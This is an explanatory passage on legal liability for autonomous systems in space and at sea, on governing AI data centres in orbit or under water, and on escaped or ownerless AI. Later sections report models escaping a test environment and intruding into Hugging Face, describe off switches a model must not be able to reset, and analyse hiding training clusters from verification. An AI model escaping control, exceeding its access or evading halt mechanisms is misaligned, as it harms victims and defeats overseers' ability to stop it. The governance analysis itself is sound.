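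Li dates the claim to January 1979, which would be just within the one-year limit, while Schwartz and Berlin give 23 March. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, half the claim and about a fifth of the operation's cost. The settlement did not mention the convention. In *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind*, von der Dunk (2010) describes the payment as *ex gratia*, meaning that the Soviet Union accepted no legal duty to make it.

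Li regards the case as a success for the convention because the two governments did not have to argue about fault. That is fair, but the case was about as easy as such a case can be, because the Soviet government had built, launched and operated the satellite and admitted that the debris came from it. Even so, Canada waited more than three years for half of what it had claimed. The case matters for autonomous systems because the satellite was out of control when it came down, which made no difference to Soviet liability under the convention.

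### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

On 10 February 2009, about 785 kilometres above Siberia, the working American communications satellite Iridium 33 collided with Cosmos 2251, a Russian military satellite that had stopped working in about 1995. Both broke up into debris that will probably stay in orbit for decades. No state pursued a claim, according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*.

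Von der Dunk doubts that the convention applied. Iridium had bought a Russian launch from the Baikonur spaceport in Kazakhstan, so Russia and Kazakhstan were both launching states of the American satellite. The United States had not registered the satellite and could have denied being a launching state. If it did count as one, the dispute would have been between two launching states of the same satellite, which the convention was not written to cover.

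Fault was no easier to establish. Von der Dunk takes it to mean choosing a harmful course when a better one was available. Russia could not steer the defunct Cosmos 2251, whereas Iridium could have moved its satellite if it had been warned. By that definition, Iridium looks more at fault than Russia, and The Space Review reports that Russia did blame Iridium. But the prediction based on public American tracking data was that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, with an error of several kilometres. An operator that moved its satellites for every prediction that imprecise would have been manoeuvring constantly, so it is hard to call Iridium careless.

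Neither side had much to gain from a claim, because Cosmos 2251 was worthless and Iridium had a spare satellite. A finding of fault could also have been expensive later. Debris from the collision may hit other countries' satellites, and von der Dunk points out that liability would then depend on who was at fault in the original collision, not on which satellite the fragment came from.

### Fault when software chose the manoeuvre

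Unlike a dead satellite, a self-steering one can set its own course. Because the law does not treat software as an actor, the claimant has to find a human mistake behind the course it took. The operator may have released the software without enough testing, ignored earlier near misses or left itself no way to intervene. The licensing state may have approved the system without asking about any of this.

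The mistake must also be one that a launching state must answer for. A launching state would normally answer for the mistakes of an operator whose activities it is responsible for under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but it might not answer for those of a foreign developer. If the developer made an error that a careful operator could not have found, and the developer's home state is not a launching state, there may be no state liable for it under the convention.

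A sale in orbit can leave a wider gap. In the earlier example, a company in state B sold its satellite to one in state D, but the only launching states were still B and state C, where the launch took place. If D's company then runs the software carelessly, D is not liable under the convention, and B and C can both deny responsibility for that company. The victim's state could accuse D of breaching Article VI, but it could not rely on the convention's deadlines or its Claims Commission. It might also argue that B was at fault for allowing the sale without safeguards.

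The convention does not specify how careful an operator must be. Li explains that its drafters deliberately left out a standard because agreeing on one would have delayed the treaty and accidents in orbit seemed unlikely. Satellite Evolution notes that commentators disagree on whether negligence is enough or the claimant must prove intent. Negligence is the more sensible reading, since operators hardly ever hit another satellite on purpose and a rule that required intent would cover almost nothing.

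A commission would still have to decide what counts as negligent. It could ask whether a careful human controller would have made the same manoeuvre. That test works for a single satellite with a day's warning, but not for a constellation that makes hundreds of thousands of manoeuvres a year, which no human team could plan. There it makes more sense to ask whether a careful operator would have used the software, given its test results and flight record. Because even good software sometimes fails, a collision would not by itself prove fault, and the victim of a rare failure in a well-tested system would get nothing.

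Evidence is the claimant's biggest practical problem. Von der Dunk notes that investigators can rarely examine the site of an accident in orbit. Radar and telescopes can usually show which satellite moved and when, but not why. To find out why, investigators need the satellite's transmitted logs, the exact version of its software, the collision warnings it had received and the test records. If all of these survive, engineers can rerun the decision on the ground. But if the software kept learning in orbit, its final version may have been lost with the satellite.

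The operator and developer hold most of this material, and the convention does not oblige them to hand it over. A commission sets its own procedure, so it could ask for the records and perhaps treat a refusal as a sign of fault. But a claimant cannot count on a commission doing so, and an operator that kept few records may be better off than one that kept them all.

### Two invented claims

Suppose that, before any sale, the satellite run by B's company disables a communications satellite owned by a company in state E. All the states are parties to both treaties. The lost satellite was worth $200 million, and its owner also loses $40 million in revenue.

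E has to prove fault. If the records show that the software had twice misjudged distances and the operator left it running, E has a strong claim against B for the $200 million. Its claim for lost revenue is less certain, because the convention defines damage as death, injury or harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Lawyers disagree on whether that includes indirect losses. E could also claim from C as a joint launching state, but C would argue that it is not responsible for B's company.

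If E's lawyers put the chance of proving fault at 30%, and the chance of then recovering the revenue at half, the claim has an expected value of $66 million:

0.3 × ($200 million + 0.5 × $40 million) = $66 million

E might therefore reasonably settle a $240 million loss for little more than a quarter of that sum.

Suppose the same satellite falls on a factory in E instead. It destroys buildings and machinery worth $50 million, injures workers whose claims come to $10 million, and stops production at a cost of $15 million. E does not have to prove fault or see the software's records. It can claim the whole $75 million from B or C, whichever is more likely to pay, although the lost production could again be disputed. B and C would still be liable if the satellite had already been sold to D's company.

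If C pays, it can seek reimbursement from B under whatever agreement they have, and B can seek the money from its company if B's law allows. Estonia's cabinet backed a bill on 26 November 2026 that would let the state recover an entire international compensation payment from an operator, even one that was not at fault. *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (Teige, 2026) reports that operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident. If B had such a law and its company had $60 million of cover, the insurer would pay that amount and the company would owe the other $15 million. If the company were bankrupt, B's taxpayers would bear the $15 million.

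If the factory belonged to a company from B, the convention would not cover a claim against B for that company's loss. Li expects this exclusion to cause more trouble as missions involve more launching states.

### Proposals for reform

Li proposes to widen the definition of a launching state to include private companies and states that procure or control the AI. This would close the gaps left by foreign developers and sales in orbit. Critics say that treaties should not bind companies directly, but Li replies that the Law of the Sea Convention already bars companies from claiming parts of the seabed. That precedent gives only limited support, because a ban on ownership is much easier to apply to a company than a duty to pay compensation, which needs a court that can enforce it.

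According to Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, one obstacle to holding more states liable for an AI system is that a launching state may refuse to share liability for badly designed software that another state chose.

Li would also keep absolute liability for AI-driven satellites only where the software had not been properly certified. Otherwise, victims on the ground would have to prove a breach of accepted standards. Li would make this change only once such standards existed. Li argues that states have less control over autonomous software than over older spacecraft, and that victims can now find out more about space technology.

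This is the weakest of Li's proposals. Absolute liability has never depended on control at the moment of the accident, as Cosmos 954 shows. A launching state can refuse to take part in a launch, but a factory owner has no say in whether a satellite flies overhead. The factory owner's government would also need the company's internal software tests, which public information about satellites does not usually include.

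Li's third proposal is a standard of care that becomes stricter as human control decreases. This would help most with claims for damage in orbit, and states could start on it without amending the convention. If they agreed on guidelines for testing, records and overrides, a commission could use them to judge what a careful operator would have done.

Graham and colleagues discuss a protocol to the convention that would define fault and make clear that a space object includes its software. A state that procured only the software might then become a launching state. That would help victims of faulty AI, but the same argument would cover ordinary software. They also consider a register of AI-enabled satellites that records each model's type, maker, operator and kind of training data. Companies may not want to disclose this information. A protocol would also bind only the states that ratified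 it, and the UN has not produced a new space treaty since 1979.

None of these changes would clearly cover losses without physical damage, such as the cost of rerouting television channels around Galaxy 15. Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026) describes Muhammad Rabeet Ali's proposal for a compensation fund that would cover more than physical damage. Governments would have to decide who contributes to the fund and which losses it covers, since almost every satellite operator occasionally loses money because of another operator.

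A more modest reform would presume fault when a self-steering satellite causes a collision and its operator cannot produce adequate records. The operator could still escape liability by showing that it had been careful. The rule would be hard on a careful operator whose satellite failed before sending its last log, but it would give operators a good reason to send logs often.

### Oil spills and capped liability at sea

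The *Torrey Canyon* disaster of 1967 led governments to agree a convention on compensation for oil pollution as well as the one on intervention. Under the current version, from 1992, a tanker's registered owner is strictly liable for pollution damage. Fishers, hotels and local councils can sue in their own country's courts without asking their government to act for them. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or similar security, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

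In return, the convention caps what the owner has to pay. The cap for a 10,000-ton tanker is SDR 7.665 million. If the damage is greater, a fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea raises the total available to SDR 203 million per spill. Some states also belong to a supplementary fund that brings the total to SDR 750 million.

This system would work well for an uncrewed tanker. Victims would not have to find out whether the software, a remote operator or a developer caused the spill, because the owner pays in each case. The owner can then sue whoever was to blame. The owner is not liable if a third party, such as a hacker, deliberately caused the whole spill, but the fund would still pay unless the attack was an act of war. A separate 2001 convention imposes strict liability for spills of ships' own fuel and requires ships over 1,000 tons to be insured.

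For collisions and most other accidents at sea, the claimant usually has to prove fault, and a general convention on limiting shipowners' liability applies. Its current limits date from June 2015. For property damage, the cap is SDR 1.51 million for a ship of up to 2,000 tons, plus SDR 604 for each further ton up to 30,000. The cap for a 10,000-ton ship is therefore:

1,510,000 + (8,000 × 604) = SDR 6,342,000, or roughly $8.5 million

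Claims for death and injury have a separate limit, which for this ship is twice as high.

Suppose the factory in E stood on a quay, and an uncrewed 10,000-ton freighter did the same damage as the falling satellite. If E's courts found the shipowner at fault, the injured workers could recover their $10 million in full. The factory's owner would get about $8.5 million, or 13% of its $65 million loss, because the shipowner's liability for property damage is capped. The shipowner loses the cap only by personally intending the damage, or by acting recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. A software error would almost never meet that test, unless the company's managers knew about a dangerous fault and sent the ship out anyway.

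### Who gets paid, and who has a reason to be careful

On paper, the space convention is the most generous of these systems to victims on the ground, because it requires no proof of fault and sets no cap. But victims depend on one government to make the claim and another to pay it. The oil pollution system offers victims less but is more dependable, because an insurer has to pay and the fund covers much of the damage above the cap. A satellite owner is worse off than either group. Its claim has no limit, but it has a poor chance of proving it, so its best protection is to insure its own satellite.

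How much liability encourages prevention depends on who ultimately pays. Unlimited liability gives a launching state a strong reason to license carefully, but it affects operators only if the state inspects them or makes them repay the compensation, as Estonia plans to. At sea, the owner and insurer pay directly, and an insurer can demand better software or charge more for risky ships. But a cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent damage, because the owner of the 10,000-ton freighter would save no more by preventing $65 million of property damage than by preventing $8.5 million.

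Compulsory insurance could also work for collisions in orbit, preferably with strict liability for the operator and a cap high enough to cover the replacement of a typical satellite. The launching state could cover anything above the cap. Insurers would have little experience in pricing the risks of autonomous software, so the first premiums would be partly guesswork. Operators with good safety records might object to paying for the mistakes of others.

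No insurance scheme of this kind would pay for harm to places that belong to no state. The oil pollution convention covers damage within a state's territory and coastal zones, but beyond them it covers only measures to prevent such damage. Nobody can claim for a cloud of debris in orbit until a fragment hits something. In Antarctica, Annex VI would at least require an operator to pay for a clean-up that nobody carried out, but there is no equivalent for orbit or the high seas. Turnock (2026), in *From debris mitigation to orbital sustainability*, cites the European Space Agency's finding that debris would keep increasing even if launches stopped, because objects already in orbit would keep colliding and breaking up.

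## AI run from data centres in orbit or at sea

On 25 November 2026 the American radio regulator, the FCC, licensed SpaceX to operate Starmind, a planned network of up to a million satellites that would run AI models in space. Nearly 18,000 satellites of all kinds are in orbit now, according to *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026). Satellites that carry computing hardware to run or train AI, as Starmind's would, are called orbital data centres. Other companies have put data centres on the seabed.

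Police can enter a data centre on land, and the power company can disconnect it. Neither is possible in orbit, so a government that wanted to stop a model there would have to act through the company that runs it or through something else the satellites need from the ground.

### What the FCC licensed

To keep the licence, SpaceX must have satellites working in their assigned orbits by four deadlines: one satellite by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

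The satellites will communicate mainly by laser, through SpaceX's Starlink network. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* says the satellites may use radio only as a backup, to report their condition and receive commands. SpaceX must immediately stop any transmission that causes harmful interference. That duty would do little to control the AI, because a satellite that stopped using its radio could keep computing and exchanging data by laser.

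The FCC approved only part of what SpaceX asked for. It accepted the plan for disposing of dead satellites below 600 kilometres, which covers two of the six altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). For the other four bands, SpaceX must submit a final plan before it deploys anything. The FCC deferred SpaceX's request to leave some dead satellites in high orbits or send them around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere within five years. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, reports that SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all of the million satellites above 600 kilometres, so SpaceX still needs further approval for most of them.

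SpaceX does not have to post a bond, and the FCC treated the project's commercial viability as not its concern. The FCC also ruled that it had no jurisdiction over effects on the environment and astronomy. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) traces the environmental argument to a 2025 proposal, in which the FCC reasoned that operations in space are extraterritorial and their effects fall entirely outside the United States.

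This fits poorly with the Outer Space Treaty, under which the United States keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers. In *Massey*, the case about burning waste in Antarctica, the appeals court relied on the fact that officials had made the decision in the United States. FCC officials also make their decisions there, and satellites that burn up on re-entry leave material in the atmosphere above every country, including the United States.

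None of the reported conditions concerns which models run on the satellites or who can stop them. SpaceX must report twice a year on the number of satellites in orbit, re-entries and actions taken in response to close approaches. An article in the National Law Review points out that the FCC's authority beyond the use of radio is uncertain, so the agency may have had no power to require more. The computing therefore falls into the existing gap in American supervision.

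### Computers already in orbit and under water

The Starmind satellites are still a plan. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that it could deploy the first ones as early as 2028, and the FCC is still reviewing other companies' proposals, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

Existing orbital systems are much smaller. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). The American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite in 2025 with a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and trained a language model on it later that year.

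Underwater centres have a longer record. Microsoft's Project Natick put one rack of servers off California in 2015 and a sealed cylinder with 864 servers off Orkney in 2018. When Microsoft raised the cylinder two years later, fewer than 1% of the servers had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, attribute this to the dry nitrogen inside and to there being no people inside to knock cables loose. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and many observers blamed the difficulty of repairing and upgrading sealed equipment.

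The Chinese company Highlander is the only one that runs underwater data centres commercially. It has two commercial modules off the island of Hainan and plans a hundred. Its Shanghai centre, only partly submerged, began operating in May 2026 and draws 2.3 megawatts, mostly from an offshore wind farm.

These centres are well within the reach of a state because they lie in shallow coastal water and get their power and data through cables. The Convention on the Law of the Sea also gives a coastal state the exclusive right to authorise installations for economic purposes up to 200 nautical miles from shore. When the startup NetworkOcean announced a test in San Francisco Bay, two California agencies pointed out that it lacked permits. A data centre on an uncrewed ship on the high seas would be harder to control, since its owner could choose an open registry, but it would still need fuel and a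 satellite link.

### When computing in orbit might pay

In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX based its case on abundant solar energy and cooling by radiation. A solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth. The main obstacle is launch cost, which was about $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026.

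Forethought, a research group, estimated that one gigawatt of computing would cost $37.6 billion over five years in a data centre connected to the grid on Earth. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion if launch prices fell to $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, with lighter equipment assumed in the two cheaper cases. Orbit would therefore start to compete at around $100 per kilogram. Reaching that price depends on each Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, flying about ten times.

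The estimate includes a large penalty for repairs that nobody can make. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year and stay broken, so that over five years the centre loses

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%

of its computing power. The links between satellites are also far slower than the cables in a data centre. Forethought therefore expects orbital centres to answer users' requests, at least at first, and leave the training of the largest models to centres on Earth.

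Sources disagree more about cooling. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators. Forethought uses a cooling rate of 633 watts per square metre for a panel at 20°C. At that rate, the radiators would cool a centre of roughly 125 megawatts, so the two sources may agree on the physics. Forethought considers such an area affordable because the panels could be light and spread over many satellites, but nobody has flown radiators of this kind at that scale.

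Forethought expects no meaningful share of AI computing to be in orbit before 2030, but expects orbit to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. The forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy first. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, citing four independent cost models in which computing in orbit costs about one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but the launch figures support some of this doubt. American regulators have cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. If each carried 40 satellites, the 100,000 due by 2035 would take 2,500 launches, or about 17 years at that rate.

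### Whether orbit is a legal vacuum

It is unclear who could control even a pilot fleet. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*, a commentary by an AI governance advocate, calls orbital servers "legal ghost ships" that governments cannot easily shut down, sanction or inspect. A court on Earth cannot seize a server in orbit, and no space treaty obliges the United States to enforce another country's privacy law on an American satellite. The commentary recommends that the United Nations designate some orbits as an international commons, and that monitoring be built into the hardware because inspectors cannot visit.

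Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) reply in *In orbit*, an article for the International Bar Association, that existing law applies to these centres. The state of registry has jurisdiction over the satellite, and national licensing rules apply to its operator. European rules on privacy, cybersecurity and AI may also apply, depending on whose data the satellite processes and for what purpose. The two lawyers accept that there are gaps. If an orbital centre loses a bank's records, for example, the Liability Convention provides no compensation, because it covers only physical damage.

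The two sides largely describe different kinds of jurisdiction. Lupi and de Sá e Frade show that states can make rules for an orbital data centre and that courts can hear cases about it. JURIST's complaint is about enforcement. Suppose an American satellite processes the medical records of Indian patients in breach of Indian law. An Indian court can rule against the company and fine any Indian subsidiary, but it cannot send anyone to copy or erase the records. If the company has no staff, assets or customers in India, the ruling may have no effect.

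The same would be true if the records were on a server in Texas. Putting the server in orbit makes a bigger difference to the American government, which could send agents into a building in Texas.

LaRivee and Petit worry that orbit could become "a tax haven for data", because no framework settles who owns the data that satellites process or generate. The comparison seems too strong for personal data, since privacy laws often depend on the person or company involved rather than the server's location. It is fairer for new information that a model in orbit derives from several countries' data, because ownership of that information may depend on a private contract.

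### What an orbital data centre needs from land

How far a state can enforce its rules depends on what the satellites need from the ground and who can withhold it.

| Need | Who can withhold it | Effect on satellites already in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | The state with the launch site | None at first, then a slow decline |
| Chips | States that make them or control their export | None |
| Ground stations and radio frequencies | Each state on its own territory | Service suffers, but the computers can keep running |
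| Customers | Each state in its own market | Less income |
| The company and its staff | The state where they are | A halt, if the satellites obey commands |

Restricting launches is the strongest long-term control. Only the American rocket Starship is on course to be cheap enough and fly often enough, so for the next few years most large projects will need US permission to grow. But a ban on launches would take years to work. At the failure rate Forethought uses, a fleet with no replacements would still have 62% of its computing power after five years, which is about the working life of such a satellite.

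Companies might also look for launch sites elsewhere. The policy writer Leicht lists Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as well placed for the orbits these satellites would use, and expects some companies to shop around for favourable terms. A country that allowed the launches would be liable as a launching state, which gives it a reason to set strict terms.

Leicht doubts that cutting a system off at its ground stations would give lasting control. An operator with stations in several countries can route around the loss of one. A state that blocked all of them would stop customers from using the model, but might also cut off the only way to send it a command to stop.

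Most operators need income from customers, as the pirate radio stations did, so governments can put pressure on them by restricting their sales. The European Union is considering a law that would let companies sell certain space-based data there only if it came from satellites in the Union's own register. But an AI company that used its satellites only for its own research would have no outside customers to lose.

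Authorities can act most directly through the company's staff, who can send a command within seconds. For now, a court can order engineers to act and punish them if they refuse, but Leicht expects this power to weaken as AI agents take over more of the work.

The American government would hold most of these controls. Local authorities and residents would lose the influence they have over data centres on land, where their opposition had blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025. Other countries would control their own markets, any ground stations they host and, in a few cases, chip supplies. JURIST's warning about AI beyond reach is therefore more realistic for India or Brazil than for the United States.

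Foreign governments could gain some influence as investors. Gulf funds reportedly bought more than a fifth of the shares that SpaceX sold when it went public in June 2026. LaRivee and Petit want the American committee that screens foreign investment to examine such stakes in space companies and their data partnerships. A shareholding could give a government access to people who can switch off a satellite, though it does not by itself let an investor do so.

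### Halting a model in orbit

AI companies have recently had to work out how to stop their own models quickly in data centres on the ground. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under rules introduced in August 2026, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

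Distance alone would add little delay in low orbit, and the laser links could carry a command to a satellite out of sight of any ground station. If the lasers failed, the operator might have to wait until the satellite next passed over a ground station that could use the backup radio.

If a model or its operator ignores the order, OpenAI's staff can walk into a data centre on land and disconnect the machines, and the authorities can do it if the staff refuse. In orbit, Leicht thinks the only options left are to shoot down the satellites or hope that the company still obeys the courts. Shooting them down would scatter debris, and Forethought estimates that each interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars, while replacing a satellite costs a few million. That makes it an impractical way to stop a constellation of thousands.

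Leicht therefore argues that governments should not allow large amounts of computing into orbit without a reliable remote off switch. The off switch could include a dead man's switch, which stops the computers unless they keep receiving permission to run. Intelsat's 21-day timer, written after the Galaxy 15 failure, worked the same way. A state could then stop the AI by cutting off the ground stations.

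The timer would be difficult to set. A three-week timer would give a dangerous model three weeks to act, but a ten-minute timer would let anyone who could jam the signal shut down the whole service. Iranian jamming in 2026 disrupted more than 80% of Starlink's data traffic in some places before SpaceX adapted. A regulator could ask for a short timer on experimental models and a longer one on models that have run safely for months.

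The switch should also be separate from the computers it controls, so that the model cannot reset it. It should cut power to the AI chips but leave the steering and radio working, since a satellite that has lost all power cannot avoid a collision. Leicht warns that whoever holds such a switch would have great power over the AI industry, and wants the rules for using it settled before the satellites go up. The FCC has now licensed the largest constellation with no reported requirement for such a switch, but SpaceX needs further approval above 600 kilometres, which gives the government another chance to ask for one.

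### A digital flag state

In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), an executive at Aetherflux, which is developing orbital data centres, proposes a simpler rule about which law applies. A bank in New York might send its fraud-detection model to a satellite that passes over a country under American sanctions 20 minutes later. The bank's lawyers cannot be sure whether the data has been "exported" to that country.

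Under the proposal, regulators would treat the satellite, for privacy and export control purposes, as the territory of the state that licensed it. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data leaves Earth or returns to it, and the satellite's passage over a country would have no legal effect. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware and that it was isolated from foreign access.

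The part about passing overhead is sensible and should be uncontroversial, because no state has sovereignty over orbit. The part about other countries' laws goes further than the maritime rule it borrows from. The maritime rule lets states with a connection to events on a foreign ship make rules for those events, a power the digital version would remove. A European patient's records would be outside European privacy law from the time they left one antenna until they reached another, and a company could do all its processing in that interval.

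That would give companies a reason to look for a lenient register. They would have less freedom than shipowners, because only a launching state can register a satellite. But a company could set up a subsidiary in a lenient country to order the launch. On most readings that country would count as a launching state, and it could register the satellites if the state with the launch site agreed, as such states often do.

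A launching state has unlimited liability for damage its space objects cause on the ground, while flag states have no such liability for their ships. This would discourage some small countries from taking on the role of launching state for orbital data centres, but a government that doubted it would ever have to pay might still do so for the fees.

Large countries can also compete to attract registrations. In its new licensing rules, the FCC wrote that the United States must be "the best place for the space industry to build, operate, and license". A digital flag would be safer if other states kept the right to apply their own rules to their residents' data, and recognised the flag only when the registering state actually supervised the computing.

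### Hiding a data centre under the sea

Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI would need to know that nobody was training it in secret. A data centre in orbit is hard to hide because other states can track it. In a September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide one under water.

One scenario is an underwater cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, large enough to train a leading model. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Supplying that much power by cable is routine engineering, and seawater would provide the cooling.

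Maintenance would be much harder. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. To fix many faults, someone has to clean a fibre or unplug a part and plug it back in. The nitrogen that protected Natick's servers would not prevent failures in the optical connections. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but this would be expensive and slow.

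Once such a cluster was running, it would be difficult to find. Teague and colleagues calculated how fast the water would have to move to keep the warming within 0.3°C, which is about the natural variation at the surface. For 200 megawatts, a cluster 100 metres wide and heat mixing through 10 metres of water, the speed is

200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 J/m³°C × 0.3°C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

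Coastal currents are usually faster, so heat-sensing satellites would probably miss the cluster unless it was in a sheltered bay or a lake.

Listening would work slightly better. The transformers would hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz, but a floating sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them. That would usually put it inside the suspected state's territorial sea, which extends about 22 kilometres from shore. Wind farms, pumping stations and ships hum at the same frequencies, so monitors would probably need an underwater robot with sonar to confirm the source. A treaty would have to expressly allow such visits.

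Construction would be easier to notice. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the required power cables, and they normally broadcast their positions. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the pods need similar shipyards, which satellites can photograph. A state that finished building before the treaty took effect would avoid this scrutiny, although frequent repair visits might still reveal the pods.

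Teague and colleagues conclude that a state that wanted to cheat would more probably build underground or disguise the centre as an ordinary factory than build underwater, because technicians could then reach the machines and the state would not need a cable ship. They still recommend that intelligence agencies watch for underwater construction. The conclusion depends on how often large clusters need repair by hand, so it would be weaker if robots could make those repairs inside a sealed pod.

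The study assumes a data centre in a state's own coastal waters. The high seas would be a worse place to hide one, even though no state governs them. Any navy could listen there without permission, low-frequency sounds can travel hundreds of kilometres in deep water, and the power cable would still have to come ashore.

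## AI that has no identifiable operator

A government that hid a data centre under the sea would still control the AI inside it, but some AI systems might have nobody in control of them. An AI can act outside its owner's control while the owner is still there to answer for it, or the owner can die, dissolve or go into hiding while the AI keeps running. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) calls the first an "escaped" AI and the second an "orphan", and credits the terms to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). Escapes have already happened, and people now disagree about who should pay. Ownerless AI is still largely hypothetical, though lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to deal with it.

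### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July and recognised that it was the work of an AI agent, but did not know whose (Cameron, *The five-day gap*). OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. According to press reports cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

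For those five days, Hugging Face was in much the same position as the victim of an ownerless AI. It could repair its own systems and call the police, but it had nobody to sue or to ask to stop the models. After OpenAI came forward, the question was whether the company was accountable for what its models had done.

### Whether the owner of an escaped AI must answer

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. He adds that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now".

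Criminal law is the less promising route. Breaking into a computer is a crime in the United States, but *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) leaves open whether the federal statute applies to a company when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Ryan Calo, a law professor, doubts that a prosecution would succeed, because it would require the company to have been at least reckless. In Britain, where the computer misuse law dates from 1990, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be an offence.

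A civil claim needs less proof, but it has to fit a category that courts already recognise. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) defines the main ones. Negligence law requires reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, but a computer intrusion often causes only financial loss. Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for harm from defective products, but OpenAI was still testing these models and had not sold them. Under a third rule, which covers abnormally dangerous activities, anyone who does something unusual with a high risk of harm must pay for the foreseeable harm it causes, however careful they were.

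Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI in this third way. The argument resembles the one for absolute liability when a satellite falls on a factory, since the victim has no say in whether the activity goes ahead. Other lawyers would prefer liability to depend on whether the company was careless or the escape was unforeseeable. That would be fairer to a careful company, but it would leave the victim to bear the loss. The choice may matter less over time. Calo points out that OpenAI could plead a lack of precedent, but a company whose models escape after July 2026 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it.

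A victim may not need to explain why the model acted as it did to establish fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior compares an escaped AI to a driverless car that runs a red light, a case in which a court can infer fault from the event itself. Lior would usually put primary responsibility on the company that developed the model, and have companies that host or deploy it share liability if their choices contributed to the harm.

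Hugging Face said in the weeks after the intrusion that it would not sue for the time being. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

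*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and the return of money that people lost, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant only $200,000. The court could count differently, but the order to change OpenAI's practices is likely to matter more than the fines. California can seek such an order because OpenAI is a known company within reach of its courts, and an ownerless AI would have no such company behind it.

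### How real ownerless AI is

An AI agent that earns money online can pay for its own computing. It can keep its funds in a digital wallet, an account that anyone with its secret key can control. Many wallets are on blockchains, which are records that thousands of independent computers maintain together. No bank manages these accounts, so nobody closes one when its owner dies.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes several ways an AI agent could lose its owner. The owner might lose track of an agent that carries no identifying information, much as people lose a pet without a tag. An agent might create another agent that nobody can trace. Or the owner might hide the connection to avoid taxes and lawsuits while still collecting the profits. In that last case the AI has an owner, but a court that cannot find the owner is in the same position as if there were none.

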